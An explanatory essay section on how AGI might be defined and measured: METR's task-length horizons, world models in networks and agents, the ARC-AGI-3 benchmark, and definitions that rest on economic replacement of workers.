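An obvious explanation for why models do worse on longer tasks is that there are more chances to go wrong, as in Aguirre's calculation about 20-step tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability $s$, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $s^n$. For an agent that is 99% reliable at each step, success falls to 50% after

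$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99}\approx 69 \text{ steps}$$

and to 80% after about 22.

If errors come at a constant rate, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, however reliable each step is. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, don't fit this. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR found 27 minutes.

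The next table compares a constant error rate with a logistic curve drawn through METR's two figures.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a constant error rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than we would expect if errors accumulated and, judging by the curve, much better on very long ones. It may have done better on long tasks because an agent can notice and fix its mistakes, for instance when its program crashes. But that can't explain why it failed a fifth of the tasks that take people about 27 minutes. Those failures look more like jaggedness. If one in five tasks at every length required something a model couldn't do, and it solved all the others, it would score 80% at every length without accumulating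 errors.

So length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. The same may be true of people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the slope for Claude 4.5 had basically caught up with that for METR's human testers.

The 50% horizon is a poor guide to what one can safely delegate. Someone who saw Opus 4.5's horizon of "nearly five hours" and expected it to get nearly all one-hour software tasks right would have been disappointed.

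### AGI for a second, an hour or a year

In the 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined AGI in terms of human working time. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams, write short articles and do most of the individual tasks in office jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects or found a company. Ngo thought that a one-year AGI would beat people at almost everything, because people can usually split longer projects into parts. He guessed that the systems that existed then were one-second AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

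Ngo's definition replaces the question of whether a system is AGI with how long a task has to be before experts outperform it. This usefully specifies how much time the humans get, which "better than humans at most cognitive tasks" leaves out. It also specifies experts, because laypeople have too little practice at most tasks to be a useful comparison. It leaves open which tasks count and how to weigh them.

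METR's time horizon differs a lot from $t$, although the two look similar. A horizon of 16 hours means that a model completes about half of the 16-hour tasks in a particular collection of software work. A 16-hour AGI would have to outperform most experts in fields such as law, medicine and accounting when those experts have two working days for each task. T-AGI therefore combines task breadth with unaided ability, and nobody has measured it directly. It doesn't require the system to have permission to act alone or goals of its own.

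The definition also works best if systems master short tasks before long ones. Ngo's examples suggest this order, and it holds on average, because success falls with task length. But Opus 4.5 failed some tasks that take people half an hour and completed others that take them most of a day. A system with such uneven abilities could in principle meet the definition at one hour while failing it at one minute.

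### Running out of long tasks

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. To estimate it reliably, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, and in 2026 it began to run short of the second group. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set was nearly saturated by February.

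Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14 and a half hours (METR's published figure varied a little) to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein also called the measurement "extremely noisy."

The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper limit of what METR could measure. METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting such a result as "at least 16 hours" is sensible, but it means the chart can't show how quickly the best models are now improving.

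Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would be free for several weeks.

METR released a new version in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical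 arguments.

These are only a couple of tasks, and METR's staff are presumably demanding critics of tests for AI. But the results fit a plausible explanation. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take a year to tell whether the choice was good.

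### What the tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task in the original set, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. The bathroom renovation differs from the typical METR task in all these ways. It involves a contractor who may not reply, a budget, and tiles that are hard to remove once they are on the wall.

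Automatic scoring can also accept work that a person would reject. According to the title of a note listed in METR's progress report, many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular programming test, would not be merged into the main version of the software.

METR has conceded most of this. In its January update, it says that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also says that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. The November tasks that people have to judge respond directly to the complaint about automatic scoring, but they don't make up for the shortage of tasks outside software and AI research.

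*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the best defence of the measure. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human completion times for those are more often guesses. But in January she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March that already seemed much too low to her. A noisy measurement can show that a forecast was too cautious, even if it can't settle whether the true figure is 10 hours or 30.

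Two objections concern the human completion times. Witkin complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its staff's peers. If those people were unusually fast or slow, every horizon would be off by a similar proportion, though the estimated growth rate might still be right. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus makes the more basic objection that human time is a flawed measure of difficulty. He does admire the care that went into the tasks, one of which (software to match payments across time zones and currencies) took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

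For a single task he is clearly right, since some things that take people a long time are trivial for computers. METR needs only the weaker claim that longer tasks are harder for models on average, which is true of its software tasks. Assuming the same of other kinds of work is much riskier. A person would need days to add up ten thousand receipts by hand, but the task would be no test of an AI agent. Noticing that a client is annoyed takes a person only a second, yet it may be hard for an agent.

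### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026 the companies themselves began to publish figures on how often agents finish the tasks that employees actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title as the September report, gives these estimates for research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
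|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. By comparison, doubling the length of the task lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points in October. The kinds of work may also differ in task length, which would explain some of the variation between them.

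In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts such data into time horizons. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart covering a single period, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests, or from faults in the agents' tools.

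These times are surprisingly short. METR's own 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces. He also extrapolates METR's trend to newer models, using an index of their scores on other tests, and gets horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of the gap comes from whose time the figures measure. OpenAI estimates how long the work would take a person, without timing anyone. METR times good programmers who may not know the particular field, and Naam says a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Some of that remainder could also come from the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured the horizons Naam uses for comparison.

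Naam further argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Taking the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) and drawing METR's type of curve through the two points for each month gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
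| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is roughly as fast as on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's claim concerns 80% success, so it survives, but it isn't true of real work in general. The 80% figures are also the shakier ones. Two points are very few for a curve, and 80% lies well above any success rate in the data. (The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure and this one is unadjusted.)

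The tasks may have changed too. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks over time. If people give easy tasks to weak agents and harder ones to strong agents, the success rate will understate the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but is less like a job.

OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under supervision. The same report says that people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Yet by mid-August OpenAI's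 research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour, so agents can run for a very long time in total without making many decisions.

Agents can also be useful without finishing long tasks alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report as finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than from fully autonomous work, though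 METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

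## World models that transfer to new situations

An agent that works alone for weeks will eventually meet a situation nobody prepared it for, and how well it copes depends partly on what it has learned. For example, a taxi driver who has memorised several hundred routes turn by turn and one who has a map will both arrive on most days, and a passenger couldn't tell them apart. But when a road closes, the driver with the map finds another way, while the driver who memorised routes has no directions from a street that isn't on them.

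A world model lets a system predict the results of actions it has not tried, much as a map lets a driver predict where an unfamiliar route will lead. The model is transferable if its predictions stay accurate after the task or the rules change. A new task, such as visiting three addresses in the best order, requires no change to the map. New rules are harder to handle because they can make the map wrong. If the city makes half its streets one-way, the driver may be able to correct the map after seeing a few signs or may have to relearn the whole city.

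### Three meanings of "world model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers who study language models use the term for structure, such as a record of where the pieces are in a board game, that forms inside a network while it learns something else. Developers of video generators use it for a program that produces simulated scenes, often in response to a user's controls. In robotics and game-playing, it usually means a component, like the one in MuZero, that predicts what each possible action would lead to so that the system can pick the best one.

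A system can have a world model in one of these senses but not the others. A video generator can convincingly show a glass falling off a table but have no way of deciding where to put the glass. A network can record the current position of every piece in a board game but be bad at predicting what would happen after an unusual move.

### A board inside a network

The best-known example of structure inside a network comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network only on lists of moves. The network learned to continue games with legal moves without being given the board or the rules.

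It might have done this with surface statistics, such as which squares players tend to use late in a game. To find out, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small extra network, to read the contents of each square from the main network's internal activity. The probe recovered the board with high accuracy. They then altered the internal activity to represent a different position, and in at least some situations the network's moves changed to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing an unseen caller announce legal moves, then discovering that the caller has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board.

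One doubt was that the probe might be computing part of the board state itself, since only a non-linear probe succeeded and such a probe can do a fair amount of computation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. A probe based on this distinction can read the board with simple weighted sums. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

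### Good directions from a bad map

Finding that a network represents the current position doesn't show that it has a map it could use to get around a closed road. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the one with the two drivers. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and trained networks on directions, each consisting of a start, a destination and a series of moves such as north or east. They trained one network only on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, and another on random walks.

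On trips that weren't in its training data, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all of its turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time. By the standards of the early Othello work, it had a world model.

A high rate of legal moves can be a misleading sign of a world model, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

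They therefore used two stricter tests, called compression and distinction. For compression, they took two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. For distinction, they took two different situations and checked whether the network could tell which continuations were possible in only one of them. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

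| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (precision) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Valid trips, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Valid trips, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid trips, detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% | 100% |

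The network trained on shortest routes is like a driver who has memorised them. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of 40-turn trips include a detour. If that length is typical, the fall in the network's success rate from 99% to 69% suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

The network trained on random routes is more puzzling. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its directions, which had streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. As a check, they added errors at the same rate to correct directions, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Yet the network still handled detours at half of its turns, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a system fragile, at least not to detours of this kind.

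The variety of the training data seems to have mattered more. Random routes include places that the shortest routes never reach. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested Li's Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both had passed the earlier tests. When forced to continue from unexpected moves, the network trained on synthetic games did so almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

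### Orbits without gravity

A detour leaves the task much the same. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a bigger change, moving a network to a new task that depends on the same underlying law. They took the idea from the history of astronomy. Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted the positions of planets extremely well but were of little use for anything else. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to many other problems.

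Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

$$F=G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had learned something equivalent to this law should need only a few examples.

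The network's force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues then applied it to five sets of simulated galaxies and used software to search for the formula that best fit its force predictions. The software produced a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each set. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

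The comparison is a little unfair because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so even Newton would have struggled to work out the force from positions alone. Acceleration would have been a better target. But this can't fully explain the network's result, because each planet's mass is fixed within our solar system and the network had 1% of the true forces to learn from.

Vafa and colleagues think the network learned a collection of shortcuts, and their new Othello experiments suggest how this happens. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had retained about as much information about the board as their original task required. Those that retained more also did better at new tasks, such as judging which player had more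 discs.

These were small networks, each trained on a single kind of data. The orbit network had 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than a commercial language model. But the 2024 study also tested GPT-4, which solved every puzzle about how three people were seated but, when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about today's models, though it shows that size alone didn't solve the problem.

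### A proof that general agents contain world models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, since the world is its own best model and a robot can respond directly to it. A simple robot vacuum cleaner works this way. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model.

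Their environment has a limited number of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and each action has a certain probability of leading to each possible next state. A complete list of these probabilities is a world model in the predictive sense. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent can see the whole state of the environment.
- The probabilities never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
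- There are at least two actions.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ subgoals, in sequence or as alternatives, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to recover the probabilities by watching what the agent does. Suppose we want to know how often a robot slips when it steps onto a wet floor.

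1. Give the robot an either-or goal. It has to step onto the floor 100 times and either slip at most 10 times or slip more than 10 times. The two alternatives begin with different actions, so its first action reveals which one it is pursuing.
2. A competent robot pursues the likelier alternative. If it slips about 30% of the time, it will choose "more than 10".
3. Raise the threshold to 11, then 12, and so on. At around 30 the robot will switch to the other alternative.
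4. The switching point, divided by 100, is an estimate of the probability of slipping.
5. Repeat this for every state, action and result.

Nobody has to look inside the robot or know how its makers trained it. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, the error is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an event has a probability of 50% and an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, the estimate could be off by up to 24 percentage points. The limit falls to about 7 points with 101 subgoals and about 2 with 1,001. An agent that can reach longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

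The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues show that we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices.

Real agents don't meet the assumption about success, because they do well at some goals and fail completely at others. Richens and colleagues tested the method on such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, behave partly at random or can reach fewer goals.

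The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent can also be ignorant of very rare events, which may matter most for safety. The guarantee covers new goals only in a world whose rules stay the same. We can infer from the robot's choices how slippery the old floor was, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot could cope with a new one. Richens and colleagues say that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge, including which of several simultaneous changes caused the others.

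The taxi experiments are consistent with the theorem. A network that fails after one detour can't reach a wide range of goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Games without instructions

The benchmark described in ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether a system can build a model of an unfamiliar game. Each game shows a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games follow Chollet's principles for a fair test, and each one adds complications from level to level. The private games used for scoring are deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

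The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful human tester took divided by the number the AI took, squared. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. If it took 100, it gets 1%. This penalises a system that tries everything until something works. A system that quickly forms a correct model needs fewer actions because it can stop exploring and carry out a plan.

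ARC Prize reports a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game solved it completely. But OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48%.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then reached its 62.7% and 99.9%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down by harness and reasoning effort:

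| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning. OpenAI found in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again after every action because the official harness of the time discarded its reasoning. That harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

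Memory probably explains most of the gap in Astra's scores. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort. In the standard harness, it built a good model of the situation but repeatedly had to discard it, keeping only a few rough notes.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because Astra's harness contains no knowledge of the games. Some harnesses do contain such knowledge, and ARC Prize found that one built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different game. Astra's harness worked on nearly all the private games.

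The 99.9% score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. Chollet told The Decoder that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he accepts this if the companies clearly report their settings and cost. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

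Astra's notes are more direct evidence of a world model than its score. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In a different harness, where it could run code, it wrote small programs that modelled a maze and its moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. It also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. During the test, Astra built a world model, in the planning sense, of a game that was new to it.

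ARC Prize nevertheless says that a full score would not prove AGI. The games are small and self-contained, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite way to win. Real work often has none of these features. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, had made the same point before Astra's release. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes him as saying that AGI hadn't arrived if the benchmark was still unsolved, but that solving it wouldn't prove AGI had been reached.

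Models may also do well because they have trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened on a large scale with the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' numerical codes for colours although nobody had given it the codes. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this risk by using private games that differ from the public ones, but practice on similar games may still have helped.

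### Does a world model have to be built in?

Yann LeCun thinks that most of the industry is on the wrong path to human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that predict what will happen and use those predictions to choose actions (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026).

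One of Yann LeCun's arguments is about how fast people learn. As Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* presents it, a teenager can learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours because they already know what happens to a car that hits a brick wall, while an AI system without that knowledge may need millions of simulated miles. This is a good argument for learning how the physical world works before learning to drive, but a less clear one for a particular design, since the teenager has also spent sixteen or more years watching things move and collide.

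LeCun's argument about design concerns what a system should predict. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues write that "pixels are not state". A driver can't predict how every leaf on a tree will flutter, and doesn't need to. They favour architectures that turn each observation into a compact summary, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and predict the next summary. Their objection to predicting pixels is more serious for video generators than for language models, which don't predict pixels.

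Goldfeder and colleagues also object that errors build up when a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as they would over an agent's steps if it never corrected a mistake. But METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit that pattern. Errors also build up when a world model looks many steps ahead, because each prediction depends on the previous one.

The opposing view is that nobody needs to build in a world model, because training on enough text and action produces one. The Othello networks and Astra's notation support this, while the orbit network shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee a world model. The theorem also supports the opposing view, since it implies that broad training must produce a world model if it produces a general agent, whatever the architecture. But Richens and colleagues also take it as a reason to build the model explicitly,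 because an agent has to learn one anyway and an explicit model is easier to inspect and plan with.

The two sides therefore differ mainly over which method will produce an accurate model of the physical world sooner. Astra's results don't settle this, because a grid of coloured squares that changes only when the player acts is close to the easiest case. LeCun grants that language models are very good at writing code. His complaint is about data from cameras and other sensors, which is noisy and hard to predict. A better test would put both kinds of system in robots and count how many attempts each needs to make a meal in the same unfamiliar kitchen. When The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* described AMI Labs' plans in March 2026, LeCun had given no date for the lab's first world model.

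## Economic substitution for human workers

A definition of AGI based on work can count either the work a machine could do or the work it has actually taken over, and the second can come decades after the first. For example, a robot that can make a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen would replace a restaurant's cook only if it cost less than the cook, inspectors allowed it, and someone took responsibility when a customer fell ill.

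### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his argument that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He preferred a single system with limited built-in abilities that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each job. Thousands of separate programs could in principle pass his test together, even if none of them were teachable in this way.

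The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so he meant the test to cover physical work as well as office work.

Nilsson first required AI programs to perform the jobs, but later in the same article he asked only whether we have the capability to automate them. One of his reasons was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts this change and suggests a way to run the test. Examiners would list economically important jobs and set a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. The essay concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all.

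A more serious problem is that an exam written for people may not work for machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that human tests were developed to tell people apart or to judge whether a person is fit for something. A driving test can be short partly because nearly every adult who drives well for that long can also recognise a child in a Halloween costume, which an examiner cannot assume of a machine.

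### "Most economically valuable work"

Morris and colleagues like that the definition in OpenAI's charter concerns what a system does rather than how it does it, and that it offers economic value as a possible measure. But they doubt that economic value covers everything we mean by intelligence. Emotional intelligence, for example, has no obvious price, though it may show up indirectly in a chief executive's success.

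The charter also doesn't specify whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it didn't intend the definition to include robots. In that case, "most economically valuable work" would mean most economically valuable desk work.

A definition that refers to "most" work also has to specify how work is measured. If it is measured in hours, an hour of a supermarket cashier's work counts as much as an hour of a surgeon's, but it counts for far less if work is measured in wages. A system that does only highly paid work could therefore meet the definition by wages but not by hours.

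Which work counts as economically valuable also changes as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that automation makes a task cheaper, and therefore less valuable, while people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. An AI could take over bookkeeping, then translation, then programming, without ever doing most of the valuable work at any one time. One solution would be to use a fixed list of jobs, weighted by the wages of a particular year, but the jobs on the list would gradually become obsolete.

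### Potential and deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that no laboratory can test whether a system meets the charter's definition, because whether it outperforms people at their jobs depends on the world outside the laboratory. They call trying to test for this in a laboratory a "category error" and give the example of a medical researcher, whose work may include large experiments on patients. They are confident that society won't let AI systems run such experiments alone, so no AI will be able to do the researcher's whole job, however capable it is. They expect similar but milder obstacles in virtually every job.

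Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only a system's potential. If a system can demonstrably do the required tasks well enough, they count it as AGI, even if laws, ethical concerns or customers keep it from doing them in practice. Nilsson made essentially the same change to his own test.

This reply answers the permission part of the objection well, since an AI might be able to run a trial even if it is banned from doing so. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anybody can build a simulation realistic enough to establish that potential. A simulated trial includes only the problems its designers thought of, so it may leave out some that occur in real trials, such as patients missing appointments or a hospital running out of beds.

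A compromise is to test a system in the real world on a small scale. An employer could give it one job for six months, with a supervisor ready to step in. Morris and colleagues describe a similar test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Like the profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, this test is easy to score but measures only the ability to make money. Morris and colleagues also worry that a system whose only goal is profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

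Even a system with proven potential may not replace any workers if checking its output costs too much. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. They expect automation costs to fall quickly as computing improves, while verification costs depend on human time and experience. People can check a chatbot's answer, a generated image or a short piece of code in seconds, which could explain why they adopted these uses first.

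| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI can safely take over | Firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| **Hard to automate** | People do the work, and others can check it | People do the work and rely on judgement that is hard to measure |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the top right-hand corner, where competition may push firms to use AI anyway and hidden mistakes would pile up. They also expect a shortage of people who can check the work, because junior staff learn by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over.

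If the cost of checking AI's work limits how many workers it replaces, substitution can increase without any improvement in AI. For example, accountants could lose their jobs because checking an AI's accounts became cheaper, even if the AI got no better at accounting.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

The share of work that AI can do depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. Suppose a system can do 95% of all tasks, and each job consists of 20 tasks drawn at random. The share of jobs in which it can do everything is

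$$0.95^{20}\approx 36\%.$$

To cover 95% of jobs completely, it would have to be able to do about 99.7% of tasks.

The calculation assumes that the gaps are independent, and real ones tend to cluster. A system without hands fails at many of a plumber's tasks and few of a copywriter's. In the most extreme case, all the failures would fall in 5% of jobs, and the system could do the other 95% from start to finish. So knowing that AI can do 95% of tasks only tells us that it can do somewhere between none and 95% of jobs completely. (It could be none if every job contained exactly one of the tasks that AI can't do.)

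Doing most of a job can still have a large effect. If AI takes over a fraction $f$ of a worker's hours and the worker spends the time saved on the remaining part of the job, output per worker rises by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

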